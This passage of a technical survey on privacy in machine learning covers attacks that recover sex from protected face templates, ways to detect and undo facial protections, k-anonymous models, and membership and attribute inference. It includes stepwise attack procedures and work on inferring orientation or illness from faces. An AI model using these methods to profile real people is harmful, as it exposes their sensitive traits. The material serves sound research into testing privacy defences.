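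That result applies to an unseen classifier but not to a retrained one. Terhörst and colleagues list FlowSAN among the works that assume a poorly informed attacker. FlowSAN's successor, PrivacyNet, handles several attributes and did well against the commercial services. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its independence from any particular target classifier.

None of these tests used a vision-language model, a general model that answers written questions about a picture. Such a model is now the most convenient unseen classifier because the attacker does not have to train it. It is not yet known whether patterns computed for older image networks also mislead vision-language models.

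### A classifier that has seen protected faces

The attacker runs labelled photographs through the protection and trains a new classifier on the results. This is the parrot attack of 2003, except that the classifier learns attributes instead of names. The most detailed experiment concerns templates, which recognition systems store instead of pictures. The developers of template protections claimed to hide sex while leaving recognition almost intact.

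*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) tested two such defences. PFRNet is an autoencoder that learns to separate sex from identity. PE-MIU cuts the template into small blocks and shuffles them, then compares two shuffled templates by searching for the best pairing of their blocks. PE-MIU's developers had reported that sex classifiers' accuracy on LFW, a collection of web photographs, fell from 89.5% to 50.2%. They had also simulated an attacker who knew the method and adapted to it.

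Osorio-Roig and colleagues first trained standard classifiers on protected templates from one photo collection and tested them on another. They then tried an attack that needs no training:

1. Run a set of labelled photographs through the protection.
2. Compare the stolen template with each of the results, using the recognition system's own matching procedure.
3. Average the ten highest similarity scores for men, and do the same for women.
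4. Answer with the sex that has the higher average.

If the ten most similar men average 0.41 and the ten most similar women 0.47, the answer is "female". The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would get about 50%. For classifiers, it shows the result for the best of the four trained.

| Defence | Attacker's photographs | Stolen templates | Classifier, no protection | Classifier retrained on protected templates | Ten most similar faces |
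|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | LFW | Adience | 91.0 | 79.7 | 83.6 |
| PFRNet | Adience | CelebA | 94.5 | 63.2 | 81.4 |
| PFRNet | Adience | LFW | 96.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| PFRNet | CelebA | Adience | 91.4 | 86.0 | 72.4 |
| PE-MIU | LFW | Adience | 91.3 | 64.1 | 90.4 |
| PE-MIU | LFW | ColorFERET | 96.2 | 70.9 | 87.0 |
| PE-MIU | Adience | LFW | 96.7 | 63.1 | 89.0 |
| PE-MIU | Adience | ColorFERET | 89.0 | 62.1 | 83.1 |
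| PE-MIU | ColorFERET | LFW | 98.2 | 57.6 | 93.9 |
| PE-MIU | ColorFERET | Adience | 89.5 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Osorio-Roig and colleagues conclude that retrained classifiers cannot reliably infer sex from protected templates. Their figures support this for PE-MIU but not for PFRNet, where one retrained classifier reached 86%. That classifier also beat the attack based on comparison with similar faces, so a tester who ran only one of the two attacks would have underestimated the leak from one of the two defences.

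PE-MIU resists classifiers by shuffling blocks of numbers, because classifiers need each number to stay in the same position. However, the system's own matcher has to pair up the blocks again to recognise anyone, so an attacker who uses the matcher doesn't have to undo the shuffle separately.

The experiment covers only one attribute, sex, and the two underlying recognition systems were already behind the best available in 2021. The attacker must also be able to run the protection, but doesn't need to know how it works inside.

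Other template defences have similar weaknesses. *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition* (2020) stores features that deliberately differ from the person's own, and covers age and ethnicity as well as sex. The suppression rates that Osorio-Roig and colleagues list for it imply that an attacker would still infer sex correctly about 76% of the time on ColorFERET, down from 97%. *ASPECD* (Rot, Terhorst and colleagues, 2024) lets users choose which attributes to suppress and keeps the protected templates directly comparable with ordinary ones. This comparability is convenient for the operator but may also help an attacker, who could search ordinary labelled templates for similar faces without running the protection.

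*Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection* (2023) warns that transformations such as adding noise to a face embedding or permuting its numbers do not remove attribute information. It tests for leaks by reconstructing a face image from the protected template.

*Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) found that compressing face templates, applying a protective transformation and adding differential privacy all left substantial attribute information. With fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a system compare templates without decrypting them, attribute classifiers did no better than chance on either dataset. But Osorio-Roig and colleagues point out that anyone with the private key can still decrypt the templates and read the attributes. Encryption therefore protects against someone who steals the database, but not against an operator who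 has the key and wants to profile customers.

### Detecting and undoing the protection

An attacker who has only an ordinary classifier can try to repair the photograph before classifying it. *PrivacyProber* (Rot, Peer and Štruc, 2022) presents a framework for such repairs and tests it against several leading suppression methods on three photo collections, LFW, MUCT and Adience. The framework recovered a considerable amount of the hidden information from every method, though the amount differed significantly between methods.

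One way to repair a picture is to shrink it and let a network trained on ordinary faces enlarge it. Shrinking removes fine detail, including the faint adversarial pattern, and the network fills in detail typical of real faces. Other methods erase patches of the face and fill them in from their surroundings, or pass the picture through an autoencoder. None of these methods requires knowing which classifier the pattern was meant to mislead.

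Rot and colleagues later used the same framework to detect protected photographs. If a classifier's answer for a photograph changes after the repair, somebody has probably altered the photograph. The detector needs no examples of protected photographs. Attackers can then reverse the classifier's answers for the flagged photographs, as in the calculation for the method of Chhabra and colleagues, or pass those photographs to a better tool.

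Yang and colleagues tested Invisible-Face against such attacks. Three noise-removal networks trained on pairs of protected and original photographs lowered the protection's success rate by only about 10%. Reconstructing the image with an autoencoder lowered it to 83.9%, and filling in erased patches lowered it to 69.7%. After the patches were filled in, a classifier correctly identified at least one of the three attributes in 30.3% of the pictures.

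Some of this resilience comes from Invisible-Face's training, during which a second network tries to remove the pattern. But the attacker in Yang and colleagues' experiment used pairs of protected and original photographs only to train noise removers. An attacker with such pairs could also label the protected photographs and train the attribute classifier on them directly. The experiment did not test how well Invisible-Face would resist a classifier retrained this way.

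Protection is harder to undo when it has replaced parts of the face. In 2024, Rot, Križaj and colleagues presented PriDSS, a method meant to mislead human viewers as well as software, in *Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments*. It keeps the eyes, nose, mouth, hair and background of the original and takes the rest, including the skin and any beard, from an artificial face of the opposite sex. It repeats this with several artificial faces and chooses among the results, favoring those that a sex classifier scores as ambiguous and a face matcher still scores as similar to the original.

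Rot and colleagues compared PriDSS with PrivacyNet on 2,000 artificial faces. An area under the ROC curve of 0.5 means that a classifier's scores contain no information about sex.

| | Original | PrivacyNet | PriDSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex classifier, before repair | 0.981 | 0.540 | 0.590 |
| Sex classifier, after noise removal | – | 0.545 | 0.603 |
| Sex classifier, after filling in erased patches | – | 0.540 | 0.602 |
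| Sex classifier, after autoencoder | – | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Error rate in face matching | – | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Repairing the edited faces barely helped the classifier, because there was no faint pattern to remove. PriDSS produced much more realistic pictures than PrivacyNet, but with roughly ten times as many matching errors. The test faces came from the same generator that edits them, which probably makes editing easier than it would be with real photographs. Rot and colleagues did not ask human viewers to judge sex or train a classifier on edited faces. Such a classifier could learn to ignore the borrowed skin and look at the eyes, nose and mouth, which still come from the original.

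### Why identity and attributes overlap

PriDSS keeps the eyes because they help to identify a person, but Yang and colleagues call the eye sockets crucial for classifying sex, since men tend to have more prominent brow ridges and women rounder sockets. Peter Rot, who worked on both PrivacyProber and PriDSS, told Computer Vision News (2024) that cues to sex are spread over the whole face, and that trying to alter all of them may produce "an image which doesn't have any identity-related information at all".

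Part of the conflict is a matter of logic, since a face matched to a name leads to the records under that name. Let I be a person's identity, A an attribute and T the protected picture. Each person has one value of A, so the uncertainty that remains about the attribute can never exceed the uncertainty that remains about the identity:

H(A | T) ≤ H(I | T),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If an attacker has named photographs with known attributes, and a matcher finds the right name for 95% of protected pictures, the attacker can read the attribute correctly at least 95% of the time. No suppression method can prevent this while keeping the matcher that accurate.

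The inequality gives little information about strangers, people whom the attacker cannot look up. For them the overlap is statistical. Face recognition systems tend to give higher scores to two different people of the same sex or race, and a higher score makes it more likely that the two share the attribute. Osorio-Roig and colleagues argue that a protected system has to keep most of these similarities to accept and reject the same pairs as before. In their tests, PE-MIU left the matching error rate on Adience unchanged at 4.72%, and the comparison with similar faces identified sex correctly for 90.4% of the same templates.

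The defenders can answer that the overlap may be avoidable. Osorio-Roig and colleagues cite work in which face recognition used features unrelated to sex and race, with somewhat lower accuracy. Commercial iris scanners do not give higher match scores to two people of the same sex, even though researchers can predict sex from pictures of the iris. A face matcher might likewise learn to ignore sex. But it would lose some information that helps it tell people apart, so any claim that a method hides an attribute without making recognition less accurate deserves scrutiny.

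### What a sound test reports

Terhörst and colleagues propose a test in which the attacker knows the protection and adapts to it. The tester divides the photographs so that nobody appears in two parts, because a classifier could otherwise memorize a person instead of learning the attribute. The tester trains the protection on one part, applies it to the remaining photographs, trains several kinds of classifier on some of these, and measures accuracy on the rest. The tester then reports the result of the most successful classifier alongside the error rate in face matching.

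The result still depends on which attacks are used. For templates, Terhörst and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour classifiers, support-vector machines, random forests and logistic regression. Osorio-Roig and colleagues used the first two, and PE-MIU largely withstood both but failed when they attacked it with the system's own matcher. A test of an adaptive attacker therefore needs at least one attack designed for the method being tested. In *Validating Privacy Preserving Face Recognition under a Minimum Assumption*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) similarly object that tests of systems that hide the face image from a cloud service often rely on unrealistic assumptions.

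A single score can also make a weak defence look strong. Terhörst and colleagues recommend one that subtracts the relative rise in matching errors from the relative rise in the attacker's errors:

(AE′ − AE) / AE − (RE′ − RE) / RE.

AE is the attacker's error rate, RE is the matcher's, and the dashes mark the rates after protection. With PE-MIU on LFW, the matcher's error rate rose from 0.55% to 0.64%. The error rate of the best classifier trained on ColorFERET rose from 1.8% to 42.4%, which gives a score of about 22.5. With the ten most similar faces, the attacker's error rate is only 6.1%, and the score drops to about 2.2. That score still suggests a clear benefit, although the attacker classifies about 94% of the people correctly.

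A high base rate can make plain accuracy misleading, so Terhörst and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which for sex is the average of the accuracy for men and the accuracy for women. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. With five categories of race, guessing scores 20%. Another common measure, the suppression rate, is the share of the classifier's original accuracy that the protection removes. If a classifier was 98% accurate on a two-valued attribute in balanced data, a suppression rate of 49% reduces it to guessing. A rate above that is worse protection, because the attacker can reverse the answers and do better than guessing.

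An overall success rate can hide a group that the protection fails. Suppose an attack reads an attribute correctly for 52% of 800 people and for 90% of 200 others. The overall rate is 59.6%, which would pass as nearly random, although the smaller group has almost no protection. This could happen if the developers trained their method on photographs that included few people from that group. Osorio-Roig and colleagues give one success rate for each photo collection, with no breakdown by age or ancestry. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Invisible-Face may work better for some groups than for others, as earlier tools for confusing face recognition did, and leave the question to future work. A sound test would report the attacker's success and the matching errors separately for each group, since the people the protection fails may also be the ones the matcher most often rejects.

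## k-anonymity for training data and trained models

A mortgage company may keep its client records private but offer a model trained on them on its website, so that applicants can check their chances of getting a loan. The model contains no rows from the records, but its answers depend on them, and an attacker may be able to use those answers to learn about the clients. Researchers have applied k-anonymity to this problem in two ways. The company can anonymise the training table and train on the result, or it can train on the exact records and require that the finished model never distinguishes a group of fewer than k people in them.

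### A decision tree as a table

In *Providing k-anonymity in data mining*, Friedman, Wolff and Schuster (2007) applied k-anonymity to the model itself. Their example is a mortgage company with 12 past clients. The quasi-identifiers are gender, age, marital status and sports car ownership, and the sensitive attribute is whether the client was a good or bad risk. The company uses these records to build a decision tree, a model that sorts clients by one attribute at a time into final groups called leaves. This tree sorts clients by gender, then sorts men by age and women by whether they are married.

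| Leaf | Good risks | Bad risks |
|---|---|---|
| Young men | 3 | 0 |
| Older men | 1 | 2 |
| Unmarried women | 2 | 1 |
| Married women | 0 | 3 |

Anyone can turn this tree into a table with one row per client, leaving blank every field the tree did not use for that client, and can turn the table back into the tree. The two therefore contain the same information. Each row matches two others on the quasi-identifiers, which makes the table 3-anonymous, so Friedman and colleagues call the tree 3-anonymous. If all of a tree's questions concern quasi-identifiers and only the outcome is sensitive, k-anonymity requires each leaf to contain either no training people or at least k.

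The rule changes if the tree also splits on an attribute that outsiders do not know. In a smaller example with six clients, one leaf contains only John, who is married and owns a sports car. If car ownership is public, an attacker can place John in that leaf and learn his loan risk. If it is private, the attacker knows only that John is married, as are Ben and Laura, and cannot tell which of the three is in the leaf. The tree is then 3-anonymous, even though one leaf contains a single person.

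Friedman and colleagues extend this test to any model that divides people into regions and reveals how many people in the training data are in each. For each person, the company lists every region the person could be in, as far as an outsider can tell. If the list has only one region, the model reveals nothing sensitive about the person. If it has several, at least k people in the training data must share the same list.

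The same test applies to rules a shop derives from its sales data. Suppose 1,000 customers carry their groceries in plain view and their medicines in opaque bags. The shop reports that 2.4% of customers buy cherries, birthday candles and the painkiller Tylenol, and that 80% of those who buy cherries and candles also buy Tylenol. So 24 customers bought all three, and 24 / 0.8 = 30 bought cherries and candles. The shop can publish this rule at k = 30 but not at k = 31.

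Friedman and colleagues' program builds a k-anonymous decision tree by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates the outcomes, skipping any that would break k-anonymity. They used it to predict who in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000, training on 30,162 people and testing on 15,060. The error rate stayed below 20% for k from 10 to 2,000, whereas always answering "no" would have been wrong 24.5% of the time.

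The mortgage tree is still open to the homogeneity attack because all three married women were bad risks. In the census test, Friedman and colleagues counted the people whose income class an attacker could infer with certainty through this attack, and found that only high values of k protected everyone.

They then replaced the group-size condition with entropy l-diversity, which for two outcomes is equivalent to a cap on the attacker's confidence. A cap of 85% corresponds to l = 1.53. Every possible first question produced a group in which more than 85% of people had the same income class, so the program could not use any question. It could only give everyone the same answer, which is right for 75% of them. The cap conflicts with the company's goal because the company and the attacker both want to predict the sensitive attribute from the quasi-identifiers.

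### What k costs in accuracy

In *k-Anonymity in Practice* (2021), Slijepčević and colleagues measured how much worse classifiers perform when trained on an anonymised table. They tested four anonymisation algorithms with four classifiers on four datasets, for k from 2 to 100. OLA makes whole columns coarser, as the clinic did. Mondrian cuts the data into boxes of at least k records and coarsens the values in each box separately. The other two algorithms group similar records around a starting record. The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found.

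| Data | Records | What the classifier predicts | Reported loss up to k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census (Adult) | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Almost none |
| Contraception survey | 1,473 | Method used | About 7% |
| California housing | 20,640 | Distance from the ocean | About 13% |
| Mammography | 830 | Malignant or benign | About 13% |

These figures come from favourable combinations, such as Mondrian with a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) on the census data. At k = 59 and above, the F1 score on the mammography data fell by 18% to 58% with OLA and Mondrian, depending on the classifier. That dataset is so small that Mondrian could form only two groups at k = 72.

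Accuracy often fell abruptly. On the housing data, Mondrian's scores declined slowly up to k = 78, then dropped by up to 17% at k = 79 because the algorithm had erased latitude. On the census data, the largest drop with OLA came at k = 85, when it erased marital status, the field most closely related to income. A data holder who considers the prediction task when choosing which columns to blur can therefore lose much less accuracy at the same k.

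Data preparation also affects accuracy. In early trials, Slijepčević and colleagues treated an age range such as 31 to 35 as a text label, so the classifier had no information about the order of ages. Accuracy was poor at small k and rose as k increased. Replacing each range with its average solved the problem. The researchers suspect that similar differences in data preparation explain why an earlier study found a much larger loss of accuracy on the census data.

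*K-Nearest Neighbor Classification Using Anatomized Data* (Mancuhan and Clifton, 2016) uses a method for training on grouped records that keeps every value exact, instead of blurring it, and hides only which values belong together. The clinic would publish the exact ages and postcodes of its three women in their thirties in one table, with a group number. A second table would list asthma, diabetes and migraine under that number. For training, the program pairs each woman with each diagnosis, which gives nine rows, three of them true.

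Mancuhan and Clifton proved that a classifier based on the most similar training cases can approach the accuracy on protected data that it would reach on unprotected data, though it needs more records. It also outperformed the same kind of classifier trained on blurred data. They ruled out predicting sensitive attributes, since the purpose of such a classifier would be to violate privacy. But the exact quasi-identifiers remain public, so anyone can see who was in the data.

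### Groups guided by an existing model

Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models*, let a model decide which differences between people to keep:

1. Train a model on the exact records and note its prediction for each person.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions, with at least k people in every leaf.
3. In each leaf, choose a real record near the middle of the group and give its quasi-identifier values to everyone in the leaf.
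4. Train the model again on the altered records.

The leaves follow the first model's decision boundaries, so the method mostly removes differences that the model did not use. New records need no blurring because the altered values have the same form as the originals.

Goldsteen and colleagues tested values of k up to 1,000 on the census data and on 421,095 loans with 18 quasi-identifiers. The retrained models were more accurate than models trained on data anonymised by three general-purpose methods, including Mondrian. The method did about as well as a tree that learned from the true outcomes for simple models, and slightly better for neural networks. It failed on Purchase100, which has very many columns, for the same reason that the EdX records were hard to group. Even at k = 2, accuracy on Purchase100 fell from 66% to 24%, while a model trained with differential privacy reached 42%.

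Goldsteen and colleagues conclude that the retrained model contains no personal data and that its owner can share it freely. The grouping does not justify such a broad claim, because everyone in a leaf may still have the same outcome, as the married women did.

### Asking a model for a missing field

Attacks on trained models come in two main kinds. In membership inference, the attacker has a person's record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. In attribute inference against a model, the attacker knows some fields of a training record and queries the model to infer the rest.

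Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues carried out an early attack of the second kind in 2014, in a study of models for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, reduce it to a formula. The attacker fills in each possible value t of the missing field, asks the model for its prediction y′(t), and chooses the t with the highest

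Pr[t] · C[y, y′(t)].

Here Pr[t] is how common the value is, y is the person's true outcome, and C[y, y′] is the share of people with outcome y for whom the model predicts y′.

Suppose an insurer's model predicts whether a customer's medical costs will be high or low. An attacker knows everything about Maria, including that her costs were high, except whether she smokes. The model predicts high costs if she smokes and low costs if not. Among people whose costs really are high, it predicts "high" for 90% and "low" for the other 10%. If 20% of people smoke, the score is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for smoking and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for not smoking, so the attacker concludes that she smokes.

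The calculation would be the same if Maria's record had never been in the training data. In 2018, Samuel Yeom and colleagues proposed an attack that does depend on whether the record was there. The attacker completes the record with each possible value of the missing attribute, uses a membership test to find which versions the model seems to have been trained on, and chooses the most common value among those that pass.

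### Attacks on anonymised models

Goldsteen and colleagues measured the accuracy of membership inference attacks before and after anonymising the training data. Half of the people in the test had been in the training data, so an attacker who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Data and model | Protection | Model, on new people | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, random forest | None | 83 | 58 |
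| | k = 50 | 83 | 51 |
| | k = 100 | 81 | 50 |
| | Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 79 | 50 |
| Loans, random forest | None | 92 | 67 |
| | k = 100 | 92 | 51 |
| | Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 81 | 50 |
| Loans, neural network | None | 95 | 54 |
| | k = 200 | 92 | 50 |
| | Differential privacy, ε = 3.1 | 87 | 50 |

For the random forest on loans, k = 100 removed almost all of the attacker's advantage without lowering the model's accuracy. The neural network result is less informative, because the attack barely worked on that model even without k-anonymity. Goldsteen and colleagues used one general attack and did not design one to exploit the grouping. The attack's average accuracy can also be low even when the attacker identifies a few people with confidence.

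They tested attribute inference only once, on a decision tree trained on the Nursery dataset. The attacker tried to identify families whose social conditions were labelled "problematic". Without protection, 61% of the attacker's answers were correct, 41% of the families it flagged were in that category, and it found 32% of all such families. With k = 100, these figures fell to 56%, 31% and 21%, while the model's accuracy rose from 68% to 74%.

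If the accuracy refers to yes-or-no answers, these figures imply that about a third of the families were in the category. About a third of the families flagged at random would then have been in it, and an attacker who always answered "not problematic" would have been correct about 66% of the time. Even before the anonymisation, the attack was only slightly better than guessing, so the test is weak evidence that the anonymisation gave protection.

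### Comparing the attack with imputation

Jayaraman and Evans asked whether attackers learn anything from the model in attribute inference attacks. They compared these attacks with imputation, which doesn't need the model. Imputation uses population statistics to fill in a missing field with the most probable value given the known fields.

They built two datasets for their experiments, one of 925,128 patients from 441 Texas hospitals and one of 1,676,013 people from 2019 census data. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from each. The hospital model predicted the surgical procedure, and the census model predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000.

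For race in the census data, always guessing the most common value had an accuracy of 78%, and imputation reached 82%. Yeom and colleagues' attack reached 65%, and the best attack, which combined imputation with the model's confidence, reached 83%. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that earlier attacks were mostly imputation.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk to people with a rare value, who may have the most to lose. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had each attacker pick, from 10,000 people in the training data, the 100 most likely to have a certain value. The value was Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital data (28% of people) and Asian race in the census data (6%). Some attackers could only query the model (black-box access). Others could also see its internal values (white-box access), and used the ten units in the network that best distinguished people with the chosen value.

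The table gives the percentage of the 100 picks that were correct. The columns show how many records from the same population the attacker had in addition to the model. Both attacks on the model also use imputation.

| Data | Attacker | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Imputation only | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| | Black-box | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| | White-box | 64 | 51 | 50 |
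| Census | Imputation only | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| | Black-box | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| | White-box | 87 | 85 | 73 |

With 5,000 records, imputation did about as well as either attack, so access to the model added almost nothing. White-box access helped a lot when the attacker had fewer records, because the attacker could learn about the population from the model. Part of the gap in the census data probably comes from a poor imputation program, which did worse with 500 records than with 50.

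The leak did not depend on whether a person's record was in the training data. In the hospital data, the white-box attack exposed about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation would have missed. When Jayaraman and Evans deleted those patients' records and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 others had become exposed. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 lowered the hospital model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, but the attacker's success stayed about the same and was nearly equal for people inside and outside the training data.

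Jayaraman and Evans did not test k-anonymous training, but the same reasoning applies to it. Grouping hides which person contributed which record, whereas the attack uses relations that hold across thousands of records. Blurring weakens the attack only as far as it weakens those relations, and Goldsteen and colleagues designed their groups to preserve the relations that the model uses. People who withhold their record prevent it from leaking, but they can still be subject to inferences from patterns learned from others, though researchers disagree about whether such an inference is a breach of privacy.

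### How much one record can add

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals as a result of having a particular person's record in its training data, but its parameter ε is hard to translate into an attacker's chance of success. By the usual conversion, an attacker could infer an attribute with an accuracy of up to (e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1), which exceeds 99.99% at ε = 10. Yet in experiments, models with even higher values of ε have withstood practical attempts to reconstruct their training data.

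Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues presented a more precise conversion at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. They assume a very strong attacker, who knows how the training works and has every record except one. Their starting point is membership inference. Let f(α) be the smallest share of true members that any test must miss if it wrongly accuses a share α of non-members. If the attacker would succeed with probability b without seeing the model, then

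success with the model ≤ 1 − f(b).

The same bound applies to singling out a person, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a whole record. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, for example, f(0.1) = 1 − 0.1e, or about 0.73, so an attacker who could guess a diagnosis correctly 10% of the time without the model can do so at most 27% of the time with it.

Kulynych and colleagues apply the bound to the state-level tables of the 2020 US census, which have ε = 10.6. Their method limits the increase in an attacker's chance of success from the release to 52 percentage points, compared with more than 99 under the standard method. An increase of 52 points is still large, but it is the worst case over all starting probabilities. They give another example in *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, published in June 2026 by SYNTHIA, a European project on artificial health data. In that case, the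 standard method indicates a risk of 99% and theirs 26%.

A more precise bound also lets developers add less noise for the same protection. Kulynych and colleagues needed about 20% less noise in their tests, which raised the accuracy of one text classifier from 52% to 70%.

The starting probability b already includes whatever the attacker could infer from full knowledge of the population. The bound therefore does not contradict the findings of Jayaraman and Evans, whose attackers gained from a model because they knew little about the population. k-anonymity sets no comparable limit on attribute inference, however large k is.

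### Attributes the model was not asked to learn

A model can encode an attribute that is missing from its training table. For example, a model that predicts who will buy reading glasses would need some internal stand-in for age, and if the table has no age column, it may form one from other fields. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) examines this effect, called overlearning, in which a model trained for one task also encodes attributes it was not trained to predict.

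Developers train face recognisers only to tell people apart, for example, yet the templates also reveal sex. The white-box attack on the hospital model gave a similar result. Jayaraman and Evans changed the ethnicity field to "Hispanic" in every record they used to search the network, then looked for units that still responded more strongly to patients who really were Hispanic. Those units must have picked up ethnicity from the other fields. This is not a pure case of overlearning, because the training data also included the ethnicity field.

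An attacker who can see a model's internal values can exploit overlearning by running the records of people whose attribute is known through the model and training a small classifier to predict the attribute from those values. The attacker then runs the target's record through the model and applies the classifier to the resulting values. The target need not have been in the training data, so making that data k-anonymous does not place the target in a group of indistinguishable records. Blurring the training records would prevent the model from forming its stand-in for age only if it also destroyed the relation between age and buying glasses, which the model needs to be useful.

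Blurring the records that people submit to the finished model, as well as the training data, offers more protection. Slijepčević and colleagues did this in their tests. The model's internal values can then reveal no more about a person than the blurred fields do, but its predictions must rely on those fields too. Friedman and colleagues and Goldsteen and colleagues left new records exact, which keeps predictions more accurate but gives the attacker's classifier the full record to work with.

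## Inference from patterns learned on other people

An attacker can predict a woman's diagnosis, origin or religion without a record about her. The attacker trains a recogniser on a few thousand other people for whom that attribute is on file, then runs it on her photograph, or on her age, job and postcode. Imputation works the same way, and in Jayaraman and Evans's experiments it did about as well as attacks on models once the attackers had enough data. k-anonymity hides which of at least k records in a release is hers, so it does not limit predictions made without finding her record.

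### The prediction in numbers

Suppose that 10% of adults have an illness that slightly changes the face. A hospital trains a recogniser on photographs of its patients and publishes it. The recogniser flags 80% of the people who have the illness (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who do not (its specificity). With b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged person is ill:

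b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·(1 − c)) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%.

Among 1,000 adults, 100 are ill, and the recogniser flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 healthy adults, so 80 of the 260 people it flags (31%) are ill. For someone it does not flag, the chance of illness falls from 10% to 2.7% (20 in 740).

The formula does not include group size. Whether the hospital trained on records in groups of five or 5,000, the result for a woman who walks past a camera is still 31%, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Larger groups may blur the training data so much that the recogniser gets worse. If both rates fell to 75%, the result would be 25%, but the hospital's own diagnoses would lose as much accuracy as the attacker's guesses. A woman who was never a patient there belongs to none of the groups, so k is not defined for her.

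A flag that is wrong more than two times in three can still do harm when combined with other clues. Before the flag, the odds of illness are 1 to 9. The flag multiplies them by s / (1 − c) = 4, which gives 4 to 9. A second clue of the same quality makes the odds 16 to 9, or 64%, and a third raises the chance to 88%. This assumes that the clues are independent among the ill and among the healthy. Clues about one person seldom are, especially two photographs of the same face, so the real gain is smaller. The 180 healthy people who are flagged are also wronged, because an insurer that acts on the flag will treat them as ill without having learned anything true about them.

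### Sexual orientation from a photograph

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, of Stanford University, made this kind of prediction notorious with a study of 35,326 photographs from an American dating site. They labeled each person's sexual orientation according to the sex of the partners that person was looking for. A face-recognition network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict orientation from the list. According to *A Replication Study* (2019), the classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, while human judges scored 0.61 and 0.54. A model that used only the shape of the face scored 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women.

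If the scores of gay and straight men follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 corresponds to a sensitivity and a specificity of about 73% each, so the classifier would be right about 73% of men, not 81%. If 7% of men are gay, as Wang and Kosinski assumed in one calculation, only 17% of the men it flags would be gay. Critics pointed out that a government or employer who used it would mostly accuse straight men.

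The objection holds for anyone who labels a whole population, but less well for an attacker who wants only the most likely matches. In Wang and Kosinski's calculation, with five photographs of each man and a score of 0.91, the 100 out of 1,000 men ranked most likely to be gay included 47 of the 70 gay men, and nine of the top ten were gay. An attacker who targeted all 100 would still wrongly label 53 men as gay.

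The other dispute concerned what the classifier had detected. Wang and Kosinski linked their result to a theory that hormones before birth influence both the face and sexual orientation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied in 2018 that gay and straight people on dating sites also differ in how they present themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found differences in make-up, glasses, beards and the angle of their selfies. Camera angle changes the apparent size of the chin and forehead, so even a model that measures only face shape may be detecting the angle.

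*A Replication Study* tested this on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. Its neural-network model was 68% accurate for men and 77% for women. Deliberate changes to make-up, glasses, beard or head angle did not affect the models' answers, and head angle was unrelated to orientation, which weakens the objection about selfies. But a model that saw only heavily blurred faces, with little left besides brightness and colour, still reached 63% and 72%. Much of the signal may therefore come from grooming, lighting and style of photograph.

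The cause matters for the theory about hormones but little to an attacker, who can use any cue that works. It does affect where the cue works, because people choose dating pictures to appeal to particular partners, and a recogniser trained on such pictures may do worse on passport photographs. The accuracy on blurred faces also suggests that disguises may not prevent this kind of recognition, since blurring hides a face from a passer-by but may leave the cue in place.

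### Dalenius's ideal and Dwork's argument

Tore Dalenius, the statistician who coined the term quasi-identifier, proposed in 1977 that disclosure occurs whenever a release lets someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without it. Nobody could learn anything new about anyone from an ideal release. By this standard, the hospital's recogniser discloses something about every person a stranger can photograph. Dalenius did not expect statisticians to reach this ideal, and thought that eliminating disclosure might require eliminating statistics.

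Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful data release can guarantee that outsiders learn nothing new about a person. Her example treats a person's height as a secret. An outsider knows only that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a statistical office then publishes women's average heights by nationality, the outsider can work out Gross's height, even if she is not in the data.

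The general proof replaces the remark about height with a coded note. Suppose a survey will report a figure whose last digit nobody can predict. An outsider has a note with the last digit of the sum of that digit and a person's secret digit, and the sum ends in 1. Before the survey appears, the secret digit is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9 as far as the note shows. Once the survey reports a figure ending in 7, the secret digit must be 4, because 7 and 4 add up to 11. The same method works for any release that contains something its readers could not have predicted, and a release without such information would be useless to them.

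Ordinary facts cause a milder form of the same harm as such notes. The clinic's neighbour, who knew a man's age, sex and district, needed only the table to learn his diagnosis. The objection that nobody carries such notes has some force against the general proof, which requires only that one harmful outside fact exist, however unlikely anyone is to have it.

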